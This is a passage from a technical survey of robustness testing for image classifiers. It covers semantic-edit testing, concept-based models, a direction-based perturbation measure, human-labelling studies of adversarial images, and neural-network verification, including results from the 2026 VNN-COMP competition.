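Standard corruptions leave out much of what varies on a road, such as the colour of the car in front. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses an image-editing model to make such changes and tests whether the system still meets requirements written in plain English. Each requirement has a precondition about the scene and a postcondition about the system's output. For example, if another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, the car must not accelerate.

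The method works as follows:

1. An expert lists features that should not affect the output and arranges them in a tree. "Vehicle in front", for instance, branches into type and colour, and colour into black, green and blue.
2. The editing model changes one feature in images for which the system met the requirement.
3. The tester runs the system on the edited images and keeps those that violate the postcondition.
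4. A vision-language model compares each of these with its original and describes the differences. Software then groups similar descriptions.
5. The tester repeats the process with the more specific features that appear most often among the failures.

The descriptions can reveal features that the expert did not list. In the driving test, they showed that teal was another colour that caused failures.

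Mozumder and colleagues tested three systems: a driving controller trained on simulated images, an object detector for a NASA rover, and a network that marks types of terrain in photographs of Mars. None is a plain classifier, but each postcondition reduces the output to a pass or a fail. For each requirement they started with 100 images and edited each one ten times per feature. Some of the results were:

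| Requirement | Edit | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate towards a nearby vehicle | Vehicle becomes green | 39.7% |
| | Vehicle becomes blue | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle becomes a truck | 10.5% |
| | Vehicle becomes a green truck | 25.5% |
| Accelerate at a green light if the road is clear | New background | 63.7% |
| | New lighting | 19.2% |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | New background | 90.3% |
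| | New lighting | 29.1% |
| | New lighting and traffic-light pole | 51.3% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |

Of the reported tests, 16.3% failed. This average leaves out combinations in which broad edits caused no failures, such as background changes under four of the driving requirements, so it overstates the failure rate across all the tests run.

The editing model might have caused some of the failures. To check, Mozumder and colleagues used separate classifiers, and for Mars a vision-language model, to test whether each edited image still met the precondition. On average 93.4% did, with a low of 71.4% for edits to tree density under the green-light requirement. They inspected samples by eye and concluded that the classifier was rejecting valid images. This is plausible, since the classifiers for the driving images averaged only 94.5% accuracy even on unedited scenes.

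The expected output can be wrong even when the precondition is met. If a new background includes a pedestrian stepping into the road, the car should not accelerate, even though the light is still green and no vehicle is in front. The editing model may also make a simulated scene look more like a photograph, which could confuse a controller trained on simulated images. This cannot fully explain the failures, because the same model made both green and blue vehicles, and the green ones caused over three times as many failures. But it could plausibly explain the very high failure rates with new backgrounds.

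### The average and the worst case

The controller passed 89.2% of the vehicle tests on average but failed 39.7% of those with green vehicles. The average does not show this difference or how failures are spread over images. If a tester makes m changes to each image and a share p of all tests fail, the share of images with at least one failure can be anywhere from p to the smaller of mp and 1.

With ten edits per image and a failure rate of 16.3%, the share of images with at least one failure can range from 16.3% to 100%. It is 16.3% if the failures all fall on the same images, about 83% if failures are independent, and 100% if they are spread evenly. An average pass rate of 83.7% is therefore compatible with a worst-case accuracy of zero.

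The worst colour matters more when an attacker can choose it. If 2% of cars on the road were green, a failure rate of 39.7% on green cars would cause a failure in about 0.8% of encounters. An attacker who can paint a car would choose green, and the failure rate for that car would be 39.7%.

### Changing the concepts in an image

Concept bottleneck models are classifiers that first predict attributes people can name, such as a bird's wing colour, and then use those attributes to choose a class. Earlier studies disagreed about whether this makes them more robust. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, say the studies disagreed because they tested different kinds of change and measured robustness in different ways.

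They tested both classifiers on images from a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. They made one kind of change by adding noise to that list, which alters the picture smoothly. They call this kind "geometric", though it is not a rotation or shift. They made the other kind in a layer of the generator that represents concepts, by switching a random selection of those concepts between present and absent before the generator produced the picture.

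The comparison used a standard ResNet-50 and a concept-based classifier built on the same network. One task had 200 bird species and 15 concepts, and the other had ten everyday classes and 18 concepts. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed.

| Change | Birds, standard | Birds, concept-based | Everyday classes, standard | Everyday classes, concept-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of size 0.05 | 27.1 | 31.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
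| Noise of size 0.3 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noise of size 0.8 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| One concept switched | 42.7 | 45.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Five concepts switched | 77.7 | 80.1 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Ten concepts switched | 90.0 | 90.4 | 6.22 | 6.13 |

The concept-based classifier changed its decision slightly more often on every bird test, but only the difference at five concepts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Results differed much more between the two tasks than between the two classifiers.

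Much of that gap may reflect changes in the true class. The experiment altered the attributes that distinguish bird species, so a bird with five switched attributes may belong to another species or to none, while a truck altered in the same way is more likely to remain a truck. The reference label was the class that both classifiers had given the original image, rather than an expert's judgement of the altered one. A flip rate of 90% therefore does not show that 90% of the decisions were wrong. Even the noise, at size 0.3, switched an average of 2.14 of the 15 concepts.

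Zhang and colleagues tested the role of the classes by adding new ones to the everyday task. Decisions were generally more stable when the new classes were unlike the original ten. Adding more concepts had no consistent effect. With 27 concepts, the concept-based classifier changed 9.29% of its decisions under the largest number of switches, compared with 9.42% for the standard classifier. With 36 concepts, the concept-based classifier changed 3.11% and the standard one 2.65%.

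Zhang and colleagues found that the concept-based classifier was slightly less robust than the other classifier to random noise, but more robust when they used gradients to search for damaging noise. It was less robust when the attack targeted the concepts. Zhang and colleagues present the attacks as a stress test, not a direct comparison.

### Measuring a change by its direction

A better measure of size would make it easier to say which large changes are allowed. Muthukumar and colleagues propose one called Projected Displacement. It scores a change by how far it moves an image towards images of other classes. To score a change δ to an image x, it takes these steps:

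1. Choose 50 training images from each class other than the true class of x. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, this gives 49,950 images.
2. For each chosen image z, find the direction u from x to z. This direction is "unsafe", because moving far enough along it reaches another class.
3. Calculate how far δ moves along u, and count any movement away from z as zero.
4. Divide the result by half the distance from x to z. The half is a rough guess at where the class of x ends.
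5. Take the largest score over all the chosen images.

As a formula, the score is

d(x, δ) = max over z of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½‖z − x‖).

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is the length of the part of δ that points along u, and distances are in the L2 norm. Changes that score at most 1 count as safe.

Suppose the only chosen image is at distance 100 from x. A change of length 60 straight towards it scores 60/50 = 1.2 and counts as unsafe. A change of length 80 at an angle of 80 degrees to that direction moves only about 14 towards the image and scores 0.28, so the larger change counts as safer, a distinction that no norm ball around x can make.

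Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate the measure with a photograph of a rose hip and four changes, each with an L-infinity size of 240/255. Heavier colour saturation scores 0.38, Gaussian noise 0.82, motion blur 1.30, and a change that turns the picture into another class 3.16. This order is sensible, but people can still recognise the rose hip in the blurred picture, so the threshold of 1 wrongly rejects a change that keeps the class.

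They then applied 150 corruptions (30 styles at five severity levels) to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Most corruptions had an average score below 1, while changes from one photograph to another of a different class averaged about 2. The L-infinity norm could not separate the two groups. DreamSim separated them about as well as Projected Displacement did, but it is a neural network that has to be tuned on human judgements of similarity, and attackers can fool such networks too.

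Severe weather scored above 1, and Muthukumar and colleagues argue that it removes most of the useful information from an image. But a test limited to scores below 1 would leave out the worst fog, in which a car may still have to drive. The scores are also averages over images, so a corruption that counts as safe overall may be unsafe for some photographs.

### How much the measure depends on its training images

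If the true classes were known perfectly, the measure could be computed exactly, using every unsafe direction and the true distance to the edge of the class instead of a guess. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that a change with an exact score of at most 1 never alters the true class. A score above 1 doesn't mean the true class has changed, because a change can move far in an unsafe direction and still end inside the class.

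The practical version lacks this guarantee and fails on small edits in particular. A change δ moves an image no further in any direction than the length of δ, so a change shorter than half the distance to the nearest chosen image of another class always scores below 1, even if it changes the true class. Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple with an L2 change of 19. If the nearest chosen image of another class is more than 38 away, Projected Displacement rates that edit as safe. The experiments did not reveal this weakness because their class-changing examples were differences between two whole photographs rather than small edits.

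Adding a single training image can also change the verdict on an altered picture, even though the picture and its true class stay the same. Suppose the nearest chosen image is at distance 100 and a change of length 40 makes an angle of 60 degrees with its direction. The change moves 20 towards that image and scores 20/50 = 0.4. Adding an image of another class at distance 60, in the direction of the change, raises the score to 40/30, or about 1.33.

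In a longer version, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) explain how they chose the images. They started with a random image in each class and repeatedly added the one least similar to those already chosen, so another run can produce different scores. On ImageNet, 20 images per class were enough to give every pair of training images from different classes a score above 1. The researchers used 50, the most their computers could handle.

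The measure can also account for where a change occurs. In one example, a corruption confined to the background scored 1.4, but the score fell to 0 when the calculation included only the object's pixels. The score for a corruption of the object itself rose from 0.68 to 1.78. Restricting the calculation in this way gives more sensible results, but it relies on a second network to find the object.

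Projected Displacement is therefore useful for roughly sorting large corruptions, but it can't replace a labelling oracle. Testers still have to ask people whether a small edit changed the class.

### Does training on small changes help with large ones?

Adversarial training with small perturbations helps against some larger changes but not others. After such training, the networks in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* coped better with added noise but worse with fog and reduced contrast. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* found that networks trained to resist L-infinity changes remained highly vulnerable to rotations and shifts.

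A plausible explanation for this pattern is that some changes resemble the training attacks more than others. Noise, like those attacks, makes small, separate changes to many pixels. Fog lowers contrast over the whole image and may erase the broad patterns on which a robust network relies. A rotation moves the object to pixels where it may not have appeared in training, which no attack within a small norm ball does. Adversarially trained networks also start with lower clean accuracy, so they may be less accurate than standard networks on a mild corruption even if their accuracy drops by less.

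Adversarial training protects a network less against larger changes, even when the norm stays the same. Muthukumar and colleagues tested six adversarially trained networks at an L-infinity limit of 16/255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet, and measured accuracies from 4% to 25%. The best published accuracy at the usual limit is about 62%.

When they also capped the Projected Displacement score, these figures rose to 32% and 17%. Forbidding some changes can only help the classifier, so the figures would have risen or stayed level whatever the cap removed. The rise therefore doesn't show that the cap removes unsafe changes, though they take it as a sign that it does. The test also gives no evidence about blur, fog or rotation, because the cap was 16/255 (about 0.06), far below the threshold of 1, and each pixel could still change by at most 16/255.

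Training on the relevant changes is a more direct remedy. Modas trained networks on random mixtures of simple changes to an image's colours, geometry and frequencies, and reports that this made them more robust to common corruptions not included in the training. He also found that adversarial training helped to prevent overfitting in tasks with little data, such as judging how full a container is. This helps with learning a new task, but does not show that the resulting classifier can withstand changes such as fog.

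A safety case should therefore not use robust accuracy under small perturbations as evidence of robustness to rotation or weather. Engineers have to test each of these separately. The results also provide little evidence about text or programs, where an attacker replaces whole words or instructions and limits on pixel changes do not apply.

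## Experiments with human judges

Every test described so far assumes that the changes do not alter the input's true class. No formula gives the true class, so researchers have to ask people. The answers show that the assumption can fail even for small changes, occasionally at the limits that standard benchmarks use.

### Why no radius is right

Tramèr and colleagues turned a photograph of a goldfinch into a pineapple with a perturbation of L2 norm 19, so the smallest class-changing perturbation, ε*(x), is at most 19 for this photograph. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to be constant within radius ε of the photograph. If ε is 19 or more, the classifier has to call the pineapple a goldfinch, so it is over-invariant. If ε is smaller, the training does not rule out a change of decision under the noise, so the classifier may be over-sensitive.

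The same problem arises with any distance that is not aligned with the oracle. An error is unavoidable above ε*(x) but only possible below it, since the classifier may handle the noise correctly for other reasons. The argument therefore proves that robustness within a ball cannot rule out both failures at once, not that every classifier has one of them.

An aligned distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building one is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every image correctly. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, a distance of 0 between images of the same class and 1 between all others is aligned.

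The lemma concerns perfect alignment. Imperfect measures that improve on pixel norms, such as Projected Displacement, remain possible.

A single classifier can have both faults. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that decides which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lies on. It measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates, and it is almost perfect on test data. If a point on the outer sphere moves along that sphere until more of its length lies in the ignored coordinates, the classifier wrongly places it on the inner one. An ordinary attack finds this fault but not the second, in which a point on the inner sphere grows in the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere and the classifier's decision stays the same.

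### Digits that change class inside a certified radius

Early checks with people were reassuring. In one of the first, reported in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 participants could still recognise the great majority of handwritten digits that had been altered to fool a network.

That attack targeted the network and was not designed to change what people saw. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted human judgment, looking for changes within a given radius that would alter the true class.

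They used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which classifiers could withstand large changes. Their automatic method for the L-infinity norm has four steps:

1. Take a test digit and the training digits of a different class.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training digits slightly, which should leave their class the same.
3. Choose the resulting digit that is closest to the test digit.
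4. Move each pixel of the test digit towards the chosen one by at most ε.

A second method changes as few pixels as possible, each by any amount. It altered an average of 26 of the 784 pixels in its successful images. The researchers made 100 images with each method and setting, and one researcher also edited 50 test digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw an image agreed on a new class.

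| Change | Share of images given a new class |
|---|---|
| A few pixels, automatic | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Careless labelling cannot explain these figures, because everyone gave the same answer on 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

The researchers then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that radius, its output matched the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with the human judges on only 60% of these images according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to the results section. On the hand-made images, it agreed with the judges 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten classes would.

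The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label even on images that people now assign to a different class. The agreement figures mainly reflect how often the editing changed people's answers. A classifier that never changed its output would score about 63% when 37% of the images have a new class, and 12% when 88% do. The 12% is therefore close to the lowest agreement that a skilled editor can produce, and is little evidence of how typical images inside the ball would score.

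Comparing classifiers on the successful attacks alone shows more about the effect of robustness. At radius 0.4, an undefended network gave the new class on 51% of these images, while Binary-ABS, a defended model with 60% robust accuracy at that radius, gave it on 8%. At 0.3, the undefended network scored 33%, and Binary-ABS and an adversarially trained network both scored 0%. The 0.3 figures come from only 21 images, so 33% is seven images, but the undefended network also did best at 0.4 and on the images with few altered pixels.

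In another experiment, networks trained to resist larger changes agreed less with people. The harm extended beyond the training radius. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy against PGD at 0.3, yet it was more over-invariant than an undefended network on images altered by 0.3 or more.

Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simple way this can happen. In their example, a classifier first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most small changes then have no effect, so the classifier is very robust in the L-infinity norm. But a stroke with a brightness of 0.45, which a person can see, disappears in this step, so a 4 and a 1 can become identical to the classifier.

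Over-invariance does not necessarily lower clean accuracy, because a tidy dataset contains clues that are robust but irrelevant. Tramèr and colleagues found that the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image predicts the digit 8 fairly well, even under changes of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding rotations and shifts to the training makes such clues less useful, and it improved the networks' agreement with people. Networks trained against large changes still agreed with people less than an undefended network did.

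### From digits to photographs

A radius of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. An attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.4 and lower a white one to 0.6, which almost erases a pen stroke. The MNIST result therefore can't be applied directly to photographs at the usual limits. Tramèr and colleagues cite two cases at intermediate sizes. Changes of 25/255, about three times the usual limit, reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and a change of 16/255, about four times the usual limit for its dataset, made a cat look like a shower curtain.

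Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these images, and the three people later classified the originals. The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

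The often-quoted figure of about 10% is a separate estimate that assumes people would correctly classify all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. Under that assumption, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The benchmark's practical ceiling would then be nearer 90% than 100%, and a classifier that scored 100% would have to disagree with people on many of the images.

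Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 percentage points. Invalid images thus put a perfect score out of reach, but they do not explain why the network scores below people.

The study used only three raters, all from one team, and examined only images on which the network failed. Some of the other 7,371 attacked images may also have changed class, in which case an over-invariant decision would be scored as a success. The attack also targeted the network's weaknesses. A similar search for people's weaknesses might push their accuracy below 90%, so that figure is not a worst case for human vision. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also reports that attacks within 8/255 sometimes changed the class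 that people saw.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, calculate the share of a linear classifier's failures that come from class-preserving changes. They assume that the true class also depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, and they allow only changes that leave this sum the same. If θ is the angle between the true weights and the classifier's weights, a restricted L2 attack of size ε causes as many errors as an unrestricted one of size ε · sin θ. At 30 degrees, the restriction halves the attack's effective size. At zero degrees, the classifier is perfect and the restricted attack causes no errors, but the standard measure still counts every input within ε of the boundary as a failure. Because the restriction also excludes changes that alter the sum without altering the class, the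 true vulnerability to class-preserving changes lies between the restricted and standard figures.

### Small changes that sway people

Changes too small to alter the class can still influence people slightly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit. For example, one version of a photograph of an omelette might push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people had to choose the more cat-like version. With changes of only two brightness levels out of 255, people chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network not used to make the images chose that version 85.3% of the time.

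The effect on people is real but very small, and it appeared only because neither answer conflicted with what the photograph obviously showed. When people had to name the class of an altered image, they made few errors even at 16 levels. The experiment is therefore no evidence that changes of this size alter the true class.

Forced-choice experiments also need careful controls. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict the label a machine gives an image designed to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement fell to near chance with controls for the choice of images and answer options. It attributes much of the original agreement to educated guesses based on features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking different questions about the same pair of images, and found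 that people's preferences shifted with the question.

Robust networks can guide much stronger attacks on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used ordinary and adversarially trained (robust) networks to alter photographs from nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and crabs. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine classes. Changes designed with an ordinary network had little effect on their answers. Changes of L2 size 30 designed with a robust network led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the changes targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Showing the images for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

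Random noise with an L2 size of 30 hardly changes people's answers, so a radius of 30 can look safe in a test with noise even though it contains many changes of class. This radius is well above the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value, which allows an L2 change of at most 6.1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, a change of 30 amounts to about 20/255 per value. The result therefore does not show that people change their answers within the usual limit.

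Bartoldson and colleagues may have found so many invalid images because attacks that succeed against a robust network are more likely to produce an image that people recognise as another class. Changes that mean nothing to a person can fool an ordinary network, but a robust network resists most of them. If this explanation is right, invalid images will become a larger share of the remaining failures as networks improve.

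### Images built to split robust networks

Robust networks and people can share weaknesses yet draw different boundaries between classes. Reznik and colleagues tested whether the boundaries match, using images that robust networks classify differently. For each image, they chose two of their four ImageNet networks and gave each a different target class, such as "lion" and "race car". An automatic search then adjusted the inputs of an image generator until each network assigned a high probability to its own target. They made three images for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, for a total of 1,008. Sixty participants chose between the two target classes, and each image received ten judgements.

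| Prediction of a participant's choice | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Built to split that network from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other participants | The same | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Built to split two other networks | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, on average | All | 67.3% |
| One other participant, on average | All | 81.3% |

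The results in the first row are close to 50% largely because of how the images were selected, so they are not evidence of a complete failure. The two networks always disagree and the participant has only two options, so exactly one network matches each answer. The average over the four networks must therefore be 50%, however good they are, and only the spread between them is informative. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network whose predictions determined people's choices reached 85.5% to 87.9% on its own images. The other three would then have averaged about 38%. The actual spread was less than three points, so none of the four was much closer to people than the rest. The same constraint applies to the images on which all ten participants agreed, so the near-50% results there do not show a deeper failure either.

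A fairer comparison uses the 17 networks that had no part in making or selecting the images. They agreed with a single person 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another, also compared one to one, 81.3% of the time. Chance agreement between two options is 50%, so the networks' advantage over chance was a little over half that of people. This comparison may still overstate the gap on ordinary photographs, because the images are ones on which robust networks tend to disagree, and the 17 had similar training. Within this group, the more robust networks did not agree with people more often, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a modest link.

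These results are compatible with the networks' robust accuracy, because adversarial training constrains decisions only close to photographs, and most of the generated images need not be near any photograph. All 21 networks were adversarially trained, so the experiment cannot show whether that training made them more similar to people. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) suggests that it did in at least one respect. When images were altered in ways that left a network's response the same, people found them easier to interpret if the network was robust.

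### Images that fit more than one class

If an image was ambiguous before an attack, the attack can seem to have changed its true class. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), crowd workers agreed with 22.01% of the labels that networks gave to attacked ImageNet photographs. One reason is that ImageNet photographs often contain several objects but have only one official label, so an attack can shift the network's answer to another object in the photograph.

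The same problem affects verifiers, programs that try to prove that no allowed change to an input flips a decision. When a proof is impossible, a verifier may return a counterexample, an altered input that does flip the decision. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's new answer. They checked counterexamples by hand for one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network, with an L-infinity limit of 0.03. Their counts give 79 false positives among 695 counterexamples for MNIST, or 11.4%, although the paper prints 12.86%, and 35 among 615 for CIFAR-10, or 5.7%.

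A change of 0.03 can hardly turn one clear digit into another. Many of these false positives probably came from images of untidy digits, such as a 0 that already resembled a 6. Afzal and colleagues therefore had several other networks vote on each original image and accepted any label with enough votes. The verifier then searched only for changes that produced a label outside the accepted set. This cut the false positives for the MNIST network to 3.2%.

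Afzal and colleagues conclude that the usual test can be too strict, because it rejects networks that an expert would trust. But their figures show only a small effect on the final verdicts, with the number of digits proved robust rising from 294 to 307 out of 993. For nearly all the others, the verifier still found a change that led to an unacceptable label, so the network's instability was mostly genuine.

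People also disagree near the borders between classes. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated digits close to networks' decision boundaries and collected 116,715 judgements of 19,943 images from 246 people. On more than half of the images, people's answers varied substantially. Some of this variation was consistent within each person. A network adjusted to one participant's earlier answers predicted that person's later answers about five percentage points more accurately than a network adjusted to the whole group, with improvements for 241 of the 246 participants. A different panel could therefore give some of these digits a different majority label.

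## Proofs that a decision is stable under small changes

A proof of stability covers every point in the norm ball around one input, so it shows that no change within that ball alters the decision, which a failed attack cannot show. Some proofs calculate how far the values inside a network can change. Others rely on networks whose scores cannot change quickly as the input changes, or on a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

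### Bounds for a network with two neurons

The following network has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1

The function relu(z), which many image networks use, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network outputs class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. On the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 0 and the score is 0.3. If an adversary can change each of these two input values by up to 0.1, the decision is robust if the score stays positive over the whole square of allowed inputs.

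Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to check. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network, one layer at a time. Here x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4 and h₂ between 0 and 0.2. The lowest score these ranges allow is 0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1. Because this is negative, the method cannot prove that the decision is stable. It does not reveal an attack either, because h₁ = 0 requires x₁ = 0.5 while h₂ = 0.2 requires x₁ = 0.7. The intervals do not account for both neurons depending on the same inputs.

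Linear bound propagation tracks this dependence. Since x₁ − x₂ is never negative in the square, h₁ is exactly x₁ − x₂. The input to h₂ ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, so relu bends inside the range. The method replaces relu with a straight line that lies on or above it over this range, which gives h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1. The score is then at least 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.5, whose minimum in the square is 0, at (0.5, 0.5). This bound is better than −0.1 but still does not prove that the score is positive.

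The remaining slack comes from the bend in h₂, and splitting the problem there removes it:

- If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, h₂ is 0. The score is x₁ − x₂ + 0.1, which is at least 0.1.
- If x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, h₂ is x₁ + x₂ − 1. The score is 1.1 − 2x₂, which is also at least 0.1 because x₂ is at most 0.5.

The two cases cover the whole square, so the minimum score is 0.1 and the decision is certified. If the adversary could move each input by 0.2, no proof would exist, because the input (0.6, 0.6) has a score of −0.1.

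### Branch and bound

Every neuron whose input can be either positive or negative doubles the number of cases. Fifty such neurons give about 10¹⁵ combinations, and image networks can have thousands. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every network. Branch and bound tries to avoid most of the cases. A typical verifier takes these steps:

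1. It runs an attack such as PGD, and stops if it finds a counterexample.
2. It calculates linear bounds on the margin between the output class and every other class, and stops if all of them are positive.
3. Otherwise it picks a neuron whose sign is undecided and splits the problem in two. On networks with few inputs, it may instead cut the range of one input in half.
4. It calculates new bounds for each part, discards the parts with positive margins and splits the rest again.

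The process ends when no parts remain, the verifier finds a counterexample, or time runs out. A verifier is complete if it would always reach an answer given unlimited time, and incomplete if it stops after the second step.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. Each task consisted of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a property to prove or refute and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 tasks in 24 benchmarks, and an extended track had 245 more tasks. Many tasks were about the robustness of image classifiers, and others involved networks that detect malware or advise pilots on avoiding collisions.

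A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer and got nothing if it ran out of time. Guessing therefore raised a tool's expected score only if its guesses were right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100 and no tool scored below zero. NeuralSAT correctly answered 963 of 1,080 tasks about sentence classifiers, but 86 penalties reduced its score on that benchmark to zero.

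| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors and adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the bounds as tight as possible. It settled 94% of the tasks in the main track. It had also won in 2025, when *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent.

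A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple gives an idea of how much the splitting contributes. It runs PGD, calculates linear bounds and then stops without splitting. On the collision-avoidance networks, it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139.

The next table shows how α,β-CROWN performed on networks of different sizes. A ResNet is a common type of convolutional network, and VGG-16 is an older, much larger one.

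| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13 thousand | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68–76 thousand | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

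A network's size alone does not decide whether a proof is possible. Some VGG-16 tasks allow only one pixel to change, so few neurons can switch sign. The transformers are tiny, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks also exclude the tasks that simple linear bounds can settle, so the success rates would be higher on a random sample of images.

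No tool proved any decision robust in the traffic-sign tasks, which is discouraging for the running example of the stop sign. The tasks used three images for each of three networks and allowed changes of 1 to 15 brightness levels per pixel. The networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 to save energy, which may make them unusually fragile, and nobody had trained them to be easy to verify.

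Verifiers can have bugs. One verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and won that benchmark under the rules because nobody produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's creators had removed most images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose faulty verifiers. ACT received ten penalties elsewhere in the competition. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

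### When is a counterexample real?

To check a counterexample, the organisers only have to run the network on it, but computers round numbers, which can affect the result. In the two-neuron network, the score at (0.6, 0.55) is exactly 0, but a computer may calculate it as slightly above or below 0, depending on the order in which the program adds the terms.

Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the input limits by a tiny amount. This slightly enlarged the set of inputs, so a property could hold on the original set but fail on the larger one, and the organisers would then have to accept two contradictory answers.

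In 2026, an input that a tool offered as a counterexample had to lie within the original limits, and Ladner and colleagues ran the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but its answer could not be used to penalise another tool's proof. These rules make the judging repeatable, but they do not establish which answer is true for the network on other hardware.

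### Training networks to be verifiable

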